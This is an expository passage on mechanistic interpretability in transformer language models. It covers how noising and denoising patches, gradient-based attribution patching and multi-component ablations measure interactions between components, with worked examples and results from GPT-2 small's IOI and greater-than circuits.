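If similar prompts keep δM and δB small, noising and denoising should rank components in nearly the same order. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by averaging NIE and PIE over prompt pairs for every attention head, then calculating the rank correlation between the two averages. A value of 1 means that both methods put the heads in the same order. The results for GPT-2 small were:

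| Task and counterfactual | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, singular and plural exchanged | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, "she" changed to "he" | 0.603 |
| Greater-than, year ending replaced with 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names (pABC) | 0.509 |

The two IOI results are the most informative comparison because they differ only in the counterfactual. For the last two designs in the table, the correlations were even lower in larger models, at 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on greater-than. As with gender bias, heads with almost no effect may account for much of the disagreement, and GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads.

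Prompt similarity doesn't fully explain the table. The agreement and gender-bias pairs both change a single word, yet their correlations are 0.996 and 0.603. Part of the gap may come from symmetry. For example, a head might have a PIE of 1 and an NIE of 3 on an IOI pair whose factual answer is "Mary". If the pair is reversed, so that the factual answer is "John" and the metric is John's logit minus Mary's, the two patched runs exchange roles and the head has a PIE of 3 and an NIE of 1. If the dataset contains both kinds of pair equally often, both averages are 2 and the average INT is zero, however large INT is on each pair.

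The same cancellation would occur in agreement pairs if half changed singular to plural and half changed plural to singular. It wouldn't occur if every pair changed "she" to "he", or replaced the last two digits of a year with 01. Interactions on individual prompts may therefore be larger than the two highest correlations suggest. Averaging the absolute value of INT over pairs would show whether they are.

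Vaidvanathan and colleagues also tested the formula more directly, on six IOI heads with different roles. They moved each head's patched activation gradually from its factual to its counterfactual value and calculated the average INT at each step. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, and its sign was negative for the name mover L9H9 and positive for the S-inhibition head L8H6. The formula predicts this proportional growth if the average curvature stays about the same as the activation moves. The experiment varied only the component's change, so it did not test the role of the bypass.

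### Transformers compiled from programs

Tracr compiles a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers use compiled models as benchmarks because they know which components carry out each step and can check whether a method finds them. In a trained model like GPT-2, the "correct" circuit comes from earlier interpretability research.

Tracr's construction of these models also removes most interactions. Every variable in the program gets a separate set of directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of all the others, and an operation takes its input only from the variables it uses. Patching a component can therefore produce an interaction only if a later operation combines the component's output with something else that differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts.

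Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured INT in all 129 Tracr programs in the repository of InterpBench, a benchmark for methods that find circuits. In 99 programs, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

In those 99 programs, noising and denoising give practically the same score for every component. A benchmark built from them can't show which direction of patching is better, and a method won't score lower for mixing up a component's own effect with its interaction. Such benchmarks can still identify methods that fail in this easy setting, but success there is weak evidence that a method will work on a language model. Designers could make the test harder by choosing programs whose operations combine several changing variables, and they could report the size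 of INT with the results. A model trained to contain a known circuit, like the one in *MIB*, may also be more realistic, since training doesn't force the variables into separate parts of the stream.

### What gradient estimates leave out

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component, which becomes very expensive for small components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculated that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once from the gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation:

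estimated effect = change in the activation × slope of the output at the unpatched run

This method takes one ordinary run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Nanda estimated that patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt would be about 30,000 times faster with this method than with exact patching.

The method replaces the network with a linear approximation around a single run, which has no second-derivative terms. Its estimate for patching two components together is therefore exactly the sum of its estimates for each, because each slope comes from a run in which the other component hasn't changed. When two heads in the same layer are patched together, the missing cross term is the change in one head, times the mixed second derivative with respect to both heads, times the change in the other. Nanda acknowledges that the method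 neglects these interaction terms and recommends patching several activations together to study how they combine.

For the interaction between a single component and its bypass, however, the slope depends on which run the researcher takes it from. A slope from the factual run approximates NIE, which includes INT, while a slope from the counterfactual run approximates PIE, which doesn't. The difference between the two estimates can differ from INT, as the example of the squared number shows. The slope is 12 at the factual value of 6 and 2 at the counterfactual value of 1. Multiplying each slope by the component's change of 2 gives 24 for NIE and 4 for PIE, instead of the correct 20 and 8. The estimates therefore differ by 20, but INT is only 12. The extra 8 comes from the component's own curvature, meaning that the slope changes as the component changes, even when the bypass is fixed.

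In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, Nanda found that gradient estimates were close to exact patching for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. Layer normalisation is one reason for the poor estimates. It cancels a change that only makes the stream longer, so the slope along the stream's current direction is zero. Replacing the whole stream usually changes its direction too, and a slope measured before the patch can give a very inaccurate estimate of the result.

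Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why the method misses important components, and corrected for both in a version called AtP\*. The first is saturation. When an attention weight is close to zero or one, a small change in a query or key barely affects it, so the gradient is nearly zero even if the full patch would change the weight a lot. AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.

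The second reason is cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of −1.0 on the output and an indirect effect of 1.1 through later layers. Its total effect is 0.1, but if the gradient underestimates the indirect effect by 9%, the estimated total is almost zero. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates. Blocking a layer that carries much of the indirect effect prevents the cancellation.

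AtP\*'s two corrections combine each changed query with the original keys, and each changed key with the original queries. Because the attention score multiplies queries by keys, changing both adds a cross term that neither correction includes. This isn't an error for Kramár and colleagues' purpose, which was to find the components with the largest effects when patched alone. They recommend checking the highest-scoring components with exact patching, which removes false positives but can't reveal a component that matters only when another one is also patched.

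They also tried patching random sets of components and comparing the sets that contained a given component with the sets that didn't. Without interactions, this gives an unbiased estimate of each component's effect. Under a simple model of interactions, the bias is proportional to the probability of including each component in a set. Smaller sets therefore reduce the bias, but then each run tests fewer components.

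### Re-estimating after each change

A researcher can recover the cross term by making one change, recalculating the gradient, and then estimating the effect of the next change. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a network that multiplies two copies of its input x.

In a simplified version with x = 3, both factors are 3 and the output is their product, 9. Adding 1 to the first factor raises the output by 3, and adding 2 to the second raises it by 6. Making both changes gives 4 × 5 = 20, an increase of 11. The separate effects add up to 9, and the remaining 2 is the product of the two changes.

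Gradients from the original network also give 3 and 6. But if the researcher first adds 2 to the second factor, the slope with respect to the first factor rises from 3 to 5. The estimate for the change to the first factor is then 5, and the total is 6 + 5 = 11. In the opposite order, the estimates are 3 and 8, which also add up to 11. The total is correct either way, but the whole interaction is always assigned to whichever change is made second.

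In the original example, the first change takes place before the network copies x, so it affects both factors. This introduces a second source of error:

| | Each change affects one factor | First change affects both factors |
|---|---|---|
| First change alone | 3 | 7 |
| Second change alone | 6 | 6 |
| Both changes | 11 | 15 |
| Sum of gradient estimates from the original network | 9 | 12 |
| Sum when the first change is re-estimated after the second | 11 | 14 |

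In the right-hand column, re-estimation recovers the cross term of 2 but still falls short by 1, because the first change now has curvature of its own. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects for this curvature by adding half the second derivative in the direction of a component's own change, which here raises the estimate for the first change from 6 to its true value of 7. Each component's correction uses only its own curvature, so the sum of separately corrected estimates would still omit the cross term of 2.

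Re-estimation takes a lot of computation because every update needs a new forward and backward pass, whereas attribution patching calculates its gradients only once. Ernst and colleagues used re-estimation to find small sets of neurons that make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. The neurons here are the individual numbers in the attention heads' outputs. Their method starts with the neurons that have the largest gradient estimates, then repeatedly updates which neurons to change and by how much. It takes up to 50 steps from each of ten starting points, and each step uses up to 100 training prompts. Measuring every interaction directly would take far more computation, since the 86,016 neurons they considered in Llama 3.2 3B form about 3.7 billion pairs.

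The table shows average accuracy with 64 neurons changed, for six extractive tasks and six abstractive tasks. In extractive tasks the answer appears in the prompt, and in abstractive tasks it doesn't.

| Model | Extractive, single estimate | Extractive, iterative | Abstractive, single estimate | Abstractive, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
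| Gemma 3 4B | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

With a few thousand neurons instead of 64, the gain from iteration shrank to between 1 and 16 percentage points. Interactions probably account for only part of the gain. The single-estimate method multiplied all its changes by one shared factor, while the iterative method chose a separate strength for each neuron, directly optimised the probability of the right answer, and could correct for the nonlinear effects of single neurons. When Ernst and colleagues tested neurons from the 16 with the largest estimated benefit for English-to-French translation in Llama, some lowered the right answer's logit even when changed alone.

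## Decomposing interventions on three or more components

Researchers knock out groups of heads with similar roles, and they test a circuit, described as a set of heads, by ablating everything outside it. The scores of single heads don't determine the results of these experiments, because heads interact with each other as well as with their bypasses. To find these interactions, researchers subtract the effects of smaller sets from those of larger ones, which splits a joint effect into contributions from single components, pairs, triplets and so on.

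### From pairs to larger sets

Let Y(S) be the network's output on the factual input when we ablate every component in the set S by patching in its counterfactual activation. Then Y(∅) is the output of the ordinary factual run, and Y(∅) − Y({A}) is the NIE of component A.

If A and B acted independently, ablating both would cost the sum of their two NIEs. The cross-interaction is whatever the joint ablation costs beyond that sum:

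xINT(A,B) = [Y(∅) − Y({A,B})] − [Y(∅) − Y({A})] − [Y(∅) − Y({B})]

Two of the Y(∅) terms cancel, which leaves

xINT(A,B) = Y({A}) + Y({B}) − Y({A,B}) − Y(∅)

Ablating either A or B increases the other's effect by this same amount.

For three components, xINT(A,B,C) is the part of the joint effect that the three single effects and the three pair terms leave unexplained. Vaidvanathan and colleagues give the general formula for a set T:

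xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) Y(R), summed over every subset R of T

Here |T| is the number of components in T, so the sign alternates with the size of the subset. Mathematicians call this inclusion-exclusion formula a Möbius transform. The terms add up exactly to the joint effect:

Y(∅) − Y(S) = sum of the NIEs + sum of xINT(T) over all subsets T of S with at least two members

Each NIE also includes the component's INT with its bypass, so a joint effect contains both kinds of interaction.

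Suppose A and B are two heads that copy a name to the output, and C is an earlier head that sends both of them the signal about which name to copy. With invented logit differences, the eight runs might give:

| Ablated set | Output | Joint effect | Term for this set alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0 | |
| A | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A, B | 1.6 | 2.4 | +1.5 |
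| A, C | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| B, C | 1.9 | 2.1 | −0.3 |
| A, B, C | 1.4 | 2.6 | −1.2 |

Ablating A and B together has an effect of 2.4, compared with 0.5 and 0.4 separately, so each largely compensates when only the other is ablated. The three-way term is 2.6 − (0.5 + 0.4 + 2.0) − (1.5 − 0.3 − 0.3) = −1.2. It is negative because ablating C leaves A and B little to copy, so neither can compensate for the other.

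### Why xINT and INT have opposite signs

A redundant pair has a positive xINT but a negative INT, because INT adds factual parts to the counterfactual run, while xINT removes them from the factual run. INT is negative if the second part adds little to the first, and xINT is positive if the damage appears only when both parts are gone.

To see this in the algebra, treat a component M and its bypass as the two ablated parts. Ablating M gives the noised run, ablating the bypass gives the denoised run, and ablating both gives the counterfactual run. Therefore:

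xINT(M, bypass) = Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') − Y(a) = −INT

For two parts that together produce an output of 1, the signs are:

| Relation | Separate ablations cost | Joint ablation costs | xINT | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough (OR) | 0 and 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both parts are needed (AND) | 1 and 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Each part supplies half | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The equality holds only when both measures concern the same two parts. A head's INT measures its interaction with everything that bypasses it, while its xINT with another head measures its interaction with that head alone. In a simple chain, where A feeds B and only B affects the output, ablating A, B, or both lowers the output by 1, so xINT(A,B) is −1. Yet both have an INT of zero because nothing bypasses either one. A negative xINT can therefore come from a chain as well as from an AND gate.

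Other papers differ in their sign convention. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) defines interactions with the same sign as xINT. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza et al., 2026) measures how much a model's error falls as parts are added, so a positive value means that the parts work better together, as it does for INT.

### How the reference run changes the terms

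All the terms in the worked example start from the factual run, in which the components outside the set are intact. A researcher could also measure each pair with the third component already ablated:

| Pair | xINT with the third component intact | xINT with the third component ablated |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| A, C | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| B, C | −0.3 | −1.5 |

The first column mainly shows that A and B back each other up, and the second mainly shows that both depend on C. Both columns come from the same eight runs, and neither is more correct. The values in each row differ by −1.2, which is the three-way term. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* also describes three-way interactions in medicine as the change in a two-way interaction when the third factor changes. It measures the interaction between two mediators with the treatment held at its reference level, whereas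 an earlier method by Taguri and colleagues holds the treatment at the treated level, so the choice of level for the third factor arises there too.

The highest-order term uses every run, so changing the reference can change only its sign. All the lower-order terms can change in size, and some may vanish. Aghilar and colleagues prove a result about a model that predicts whether three random bits contain an odd number of ones. Replacing any of the bits with a random bit makes the prediction no better than a coin flip and raises the average squared error from 0 to 1/2. If the reference is the model with all three bits replaced, restoring one or two of them leaves the error at 1/2, so only the three-way term is nonzero. If the reference is the intact model, replacing any one, two or three bits raises the error by 1/2, so each single term is 1/2, each pair term is −1/2 and the three-way term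 is 1/2.

Aghilar and colleagues show that, in this example, some standard pair scores are zero for every pair and so miss the three-way interaction, while others spread it over the pairs as values of plus or minus 1/4. This is a problem for any method that reports one number per pair, though their proof covers only this model.

Another option is to average over many references. *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) replaces the inputs not being studied with random samples from a dataset and averages the output. The terms then depend on the dataset instead of on one arbitrary counterfactual prompt.

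### The cost of a full decomposition

A full decomposition of n components takes 2ⁿ runs for each prompt pair. Ten heads need 1,024 runs, which is manageable. Aghilar and colleagues took ten heads from the IOI circuit and ran every subset of them. All 26 heads of that circuit would need about 67 million runs, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would need about 2 × 10⁴³.

High-order terms are also harder to measure precisely. A three-way term adds and subtracts eight outputs, so if each average output has an independent sampling error, the error of the term is nearly three times as large as that of a single output. Using the same prompt pairs for every run reduces this error because much of the variation between prompts cancels. Aghilar and colleagues similarly use the same sample of random replacement values for all four runs of a pair, and prove that this lowers the variance if the outputs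 for sets that differ by one part are sufficiently correlated.

MacLeod and colleagues suggest comparing the effect of ablating a set of components with the sum of the components' single effects before attempting any decomposition. This check takes little compute. A difference means that some of the components interact, although it doesn't identify which ones. If there is no difference, the interactions may be absent or may cancel. MacLeod and colleagues also point out that researchers who measure only single effects are assuming that every interaction is zero.

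### Stopping at pairs

The simplest way to save runs is to measure single components and pairs and assume that all larger terms are zero. This takes 352 runs for the 26 IOI heads and 10,441 for all 144 heads. It works well if interactions involve only two components, but measuring a few pairs may not be enough to show whether this is true.

Including pair terms can make a prediction worse. In the worked example, the single effects add up to 2.9, fairly close to the true joint effect of 2.6, but adding the pair terms raises the prediction to 3.8. If any one of three heads is enough to produce the behavior, ablating one or two of them has no effect, so every single and pair term is zero. The entire effect is in the three-way term, which this method leaves out.

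Researchers can assume that only a few interactions matter, instead of limiting how many components each interaction can involve. *SPEX* (2025) uses this assumption to find interactions among the words or sentences in a prompt without testing every combination. The computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, while for common alternatives it grows at least as fast as that number raised to the order of the interaction. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that an earlier framework stopped working at about 20 inputs, while *SPEX* can handle about 1,000. These methods find interactions among inputs, and interactions between a network's components may not be equally sparse.

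### Conditioning on a removed set

Often the researcher already knows part of a circuit and wants to find what interacts with it. Gong and colleagues ablate the known set S first and then measure the effect of also ablating a candidate u. They prove that this effect already contains every interaction between the candidate and the set:

Y(S) − Y(S ∪ {u}) = NIE(u) + sum of xINT(R ∪ {u}) over all non-empty subsets R of S

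Subtracting the candidate's individual effect, NIE(u), from the change in effect when u is added to S leaves the sum of u's interactions with S, including high-order ones. This follows because the decompositions of S ∪ {u} and S share every term that doesn't contain u. Gong and colleagues apply this identity to all the logits at once, but it also holds for a single logit difference.

This method needs two shared runs and two more for each candidate. If S contains the three name movers in GPT-2 small, testing the other 141 heads takes 284 runs. Pairing every candidate with every name mover would take 423 runs for the pairs alone and still omit the higher-order terms. Conditioning can also reveal a backup that does nothing in the intact model. Gong and colleagues construct a case in which such a backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect,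 so one can tell them apart only after removing S.

Conditioning gives a sum of interactions, so interactions with opposite signs can cancel. In the worked example, ablating B raises A's effect from 0.5 to 2.0, which shows that A is a backup. Ablating both B and C leaves A's effect at 0.5, because the three interactions (1.5, −0.3 and −1.2) add up to zero. A researcher who had ablated C as well as B would have concluded that A did not interact with the removed set.

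The score that Gong and colleagues use to rank candidates can also miss a change of sign. It compares the squared size of a candidate's effect before and after the removal, so a candidate whose effect goes from −0.3 to +0.3 would score zero, even though its interactions with the set add up to 0.6. This matters little for finding backups, since a dormant backup's effect starts near zero. The signed change in the logit difference is more informative for studying components that switch from harmful to helpful.

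### Shapley values for many components

The Shapley value, which splits a two-way interaction equally, extends to any number of components. Each component receives its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in:

share of A = NIE(A) + sum of xINT(T)/|T| over every set T that contains A and at least one other component

In the example, A's share is 0.5 + 1.5/2 − 0.3/2 − 1.2/3 = 0.7. B's share is 0.6 and C's is 1.3, and the three add up to the joint effect of 2.6. Starting from the run with all three ablated would give the same shares, so Shapley values don't depend on which run is the reference. Calculating them exactly still takes all 2ⁿ runs, but researchers can estimate them by ablating the components in a sample of random orders.

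As with two factors, the Shapley values don't show the interactions they include. Three independent components with effects of 0.7, 0.6 and 1.3 would have the same Shapley values as the components in the worked example. There, ablating A has an effect of 0.5 on its own and 2.0 after B is ablated, so A's Shapley value of 0.7 doesn't predict either effect well.

In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) object to the equal split itself. They study how much each changed input feature contributes to a change in a model's output, for example when a loan applicant opens a checking account and improves a poor credit history. An equal split gives both changes the same credit for their interaction, even if one contributes to it mostly at the start and the other mostly at the end. They therefore divide each change into small steps and apply the Shapley method to the steps. If two inputs both go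 from 0 to 1 and their interaction is x₁²x₂, very small steps give two thirds of it to x₁ and one third to x₂. On a dataset of German loan applications, their method changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases. Applying it to network components would require partly patched activations, which may not occur on any real input, and would still give only one number per component.

Aghilar and colleagues preserve more information by reporting how a component's contribution varies with the state of the others. In the worked example, A contributes 0.2 when only C is ablated, 0.5 when B and C are both ablated or both intact, and 2.0 when only B is ablated. They call the smallest contribution, 0.2, A's uniqueness. Redundancy is how far the smallest contribution falls below A's contribution with all the others ablated, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Synergy is how far the largest contribution exceeds the same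 0.5, 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. A therefore has both redundancy and synergy, which a single signed score could not show. For large sets, researchers can test only a sample of the combinations, and if the sample misses the one in which the component contributes least, the estimate of its uniqueness will be too high.

### Patching components one after another

In cumulative patching, the researcher patches one component, leaves it patched while adding the next, and credits each component with the change it produces. The credits always add up to the joint effect, but they depend on the order. Three of the six possible orders in the worked example give:

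| Order of ablation | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

B's credit ranges from 0.1 to 1.9 even though the network and the prompts are the same. Averaging each component's credit over all six orders gives its Shapley value.

In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) used the order dependence deliberately. They trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. They suspected that the first head collected the count at the letter and the second passed it on to the final position. To test this, they changed one character of the string and patched the resulting activations cumulatively, once from the lowest layer up and once from the highest layer down.

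Huang and colleagues patched the two head outputs in both orders. Each time, the first patch accounted for essentially the whole effect and the second did almost nothing. This is the pattern of a chain, with a strongly negative xINT. If the heads had been backups, the second patch would have accounted for the effect in both orders. With only one order, they could have attributed the whole effect to either head, depending on which they patched first.

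### Faithfulness as a joint effect

Researchers often judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which measures how well it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Vaidvanathan and colleagues write this as the lost output, Y(∅) − Y(everything outside the circuit), where zero is a perfect score. For the 26 IOI heads, this is the effect of ablating the other 118 heads together. It therefore includes 118 single effects, 6,903 pair terms and a vast number of interactions among three or more heads. A score near zero could mean that the other heads don't matter, or that their effects cancel.

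The score also depends on the circuit being intact. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured what happens when it isn't, using 1,000 pABC prompt pairs in GPT-2 small:

| Ablated heads | Average fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This was true of 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't explain it. The cross-interaction between the two groups combines every term that includes at least one head from each group. It is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or −2.52 when calculated from the unrounded values.

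Ablating the 118 other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated. These heads therefore help the model when the circuit is present and push it towards the wrong name when it is absent. The faithfulness score includes only the first effect. In a related 2024 experiment, Claudia Shi and colleagues found that removing the IOI circuit's connections did more damage than removing the whole model.

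The loss also depends on the replacement activations. When Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' activations with averages instead of activations from individual pABC prompts, the loss was less than 0.5. A faithfulness score therefore measures the circuit together with a particular state of the rest of the network.

### Pairs and triplets in a single-cell model

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) compared interactions of different orders in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. The components were learned features associated with biological processes such as cell division. Kendiukhov tested eight triplets, each containing one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. The features in each triplet were set to zero individually, in pairs and all together, giving seven combinations.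 Kendiukhov used 200 cells for each combination and measured the change in features at layer 17.

The measure was the size of the joint effect divided by the sum of the sizes of the single effects, so a ratio of 1 would mean the effects add. An earlier study by Kendiukhov found a median ratio of 0.74 for 20 pairs of features. The seven triplets from a single process had an average ratio of 0.59, and the one triplet that mixed two processes had a ratio of 0.56. Of 5,000 measured effects on layer-17 features, 4,703 were smaller than the sum, 290 were about equal to it and only 7 were larger.

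The low ratios don't support Kendiukhov's conclusion that redundancy deepens as more features are combined and that the model has no logic gates that need several features at once. If features backed each other up, ablating them together would have a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects, giving a ratio above one. A gate that needs all three features would give a ratio of one third. Low ratios in an ablation experiment therefore suggest dependence, and some of the features may form chains, since those in each triplet come from successive layers. The mixed triplet's ratio also gives little reason to think that the low values come from features duplicating information about the same process, though one triplet is weak evidence.

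The fall in the ratio from 0.74 for pairs to 0.59 for triples doesn't show that interactions strengthen with order, because pair interactions alone could lower it even further. If every single effect is 1, a pair ratio of 0.74 means a joint effect of 1.48 and an xINT of −0.52. Three such pairs with no three-way term would give a joint effect of 3 − 1.56 = 1.44, or a ratio of 0.48. The reported 0.59 is higher, which implies a three-way term of about +0.33 that partly offsets the pair terms. This calculation is rough because the real single effects aren't equal.

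The ratio can also fall below 1 without any interaction, because it ignores the signs of the single effects. If one feature raises a layer-17 feature by 1 and another lowers it by 0.5, their joint effect of 0.5 is additive, but the ratio is one third. Kendiukhov also calculated the signed three-way term, whose distribution would be better evidence about higher-order interactions than the ratios.

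## What interactions reveal about redundant, dependent and opposing components

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is a good test of whether interactions reveal how components work together, because Wang and colleagues had already identified the roles of its 26 heads from group ablations and attention patterns. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured PIE, INT and NIE for every head on 1,000 pairs of IOI and pABC prompts, then ablated heads in pairs and groups. Heads with the same role mostly showed the same pattern of PIE, INT and NIE, but some patterns had more than one cause.

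### What each ranking misses

The table gives average effects on the logit difference for ten of the model's heads. All 144 heads are ranked from 1 (most helpful) to 144 (most harmful).

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
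| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | 0.021 | −0.828 | 143 | 143 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

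Ranking by NIE undervalues heads that the rest of the model can replace. Restoring L9H9 in a pABC run raises the logit difference by 2.575, because it adds "Mary" to a computation that otherwise has little to favor either name. Noising L9H9 in the factual run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because other heads still supply "Mary" and later heads change their output in response. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers also drop in the ranking, from between 4th and 12th by PIE to between 15th and 128th by NIE.

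L9H6 is the most misleading case. It copies the right name, but noising it raises the logit difference, so its NIE makes it look like the third most harmful head in the model. This may be because the negative name movers react to its output. In 2024, Callum McDougall and colleagues found that one of them, L10H7, mainly suppresses words that earlier layers have made likely. If L9H6 makes "Mary" more likely and L10H7 responds by suppressing it, removing L9H6 also removes some of the suppression.

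Ranking by PIE undervalues heads that only prepare information for others. L5H5 helps signal which name is repeated, and noising it lowers performance by 1.082, but its PIE is close to zero because later heads can't use that signal in a pABC run. L8H6, the most important head by NIE, ranks 133rd by PIE for much the same reason.

The sign of INT does not show whether a component helps or harms the model, because L5H5 and L10H7 both have a positive INT but opposite effects. L9H9 and L10H10 both have a negative INT, but one would need to ablate them together to find out whether they replace each other.

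### Dependence, backup and conditional harm

The cross-interaction, xINT, is the change in one head's NIE when another head or group is already ablated. The table shows five heads, one of them under two conditions.

| Head | Already ablated | NIE in the intact model | NIE after that ablation | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L5H5, induction | L8H6, S-inhibition | 1.08 | 0.58 | −0.50 |
| L10H2, backup | The three name movers | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
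| L10H1, backup | The three name movers | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 |
| L11H2, backup | The three name movers | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |
| L10H7, negative name mover | L8H6, S-inhibition | −1.25 | −0.62 | +0.63 |
| L10H7, negative name mover | The three name movers | −1.25 | 0.27 | +1.52 |

L5H5 loses almost half its effect when L8H6 is removed, which fits the view that induction heads send their signal through S-inhibition heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested every pairing of the four S-inhibition heads with the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. All 36 interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503. This is strong evidence for serial dependence, although some of the interactions are tiny. Two parallel heads that are both needed could also produce a negative interaction, but these nine heads are in earlier layers and Wang and colleagues had already traced their signal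 to the S-inhibition heads.

L10H2 behaves as expected of a backup, with little effect in the intact model and a sixfold larger effect once the name movers are ablated. L11H2 changes from harmful to helpful. Its xINT is 0.008 with L9H9 alone and 0.596 with all three name movers, so a search that paired each backup with just the strongest name mover would have missed it.

Of the four backups that resemble name movers, only L10H6 has a noticeably larger effect when the name movers are gone, by 0.097. Surprisingly, L10H1 has about the same effect with or without the name movers, even though its INT is negative. The same is true of L10H10 and L9H0, whose cross-interactions with the name movers are −0.015 and 0.009. The negative INT of these three heads must therefore come from something else in the bypass, such as normalisation or other heads.

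L10H7 shows a third relation, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues call conditional harm. Ablating L8H6 halves the damage that L10H7 does, and ablating the name movers makes L10H7 helpful. This makes sense if L10H7 suppresses names that earlier heads have promoted, because ablating those heads leaves less of "Mary" to suppress. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have a positive xINT. The name movers and L10H2 also have a positive xINT, but L10H2 takes over a lost function, whereas L10H7 stops opposing one. Interpreting the sign of xINT therefore also requires the sign of each head's own effect.

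### Overlapping MLP layers in the greater-than task

Components can also overlap partially. In the "greater than" task, GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one. Hanna and colleagues had described each early MLP layer as relying on the layers before it, except that MLP 2 did not rely on MLP 1.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated these layers in pairs, replacing each layer's output with its average over prompts whose year ends in 01. They measured the average logit of the endings above the starting year minus the average logit of the others. Ablating MLP 1 lowered this difference by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects.

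| Pair of MLP layers | xINT with average activations | xINT with activations from the matched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| 0 and 3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

If the layers formed only a chain, no pair should have a positive xINT. MLP 2 has a positive xINT with both MLP 1 and MLP 3, so its function seems to overlap with theirs. MLP 3 may also read from MLP 2, as Hanna claims, because xINT combines overlap and dependence in one number, and the overlap may outweigh the dependence. Unlike in the IOI task, there were no earlier group ablations to check these results against. The signs are the same under both kinds of replacement, so they don't depend on using averages.

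### Self-repair

Backup heads are one form of self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for damage to an earlier part. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a version they called the Hydra effect. When they ablated whole attention layers while a language model recalled facts, another attention layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely word. After an ablation, these layers can lower it less, which also helps the model recover. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training, so dropout couldn't have caused the compensation.

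Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda extended this work in 2024 to individual heads, several families of models and ordinary text. Repair was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot the original effect. Besides backup heads, they found that rescaling by the final layer normalisation contributed to the repair, as did a small number of neurons that normally suppress the head's answer and do so less when the head is removed.

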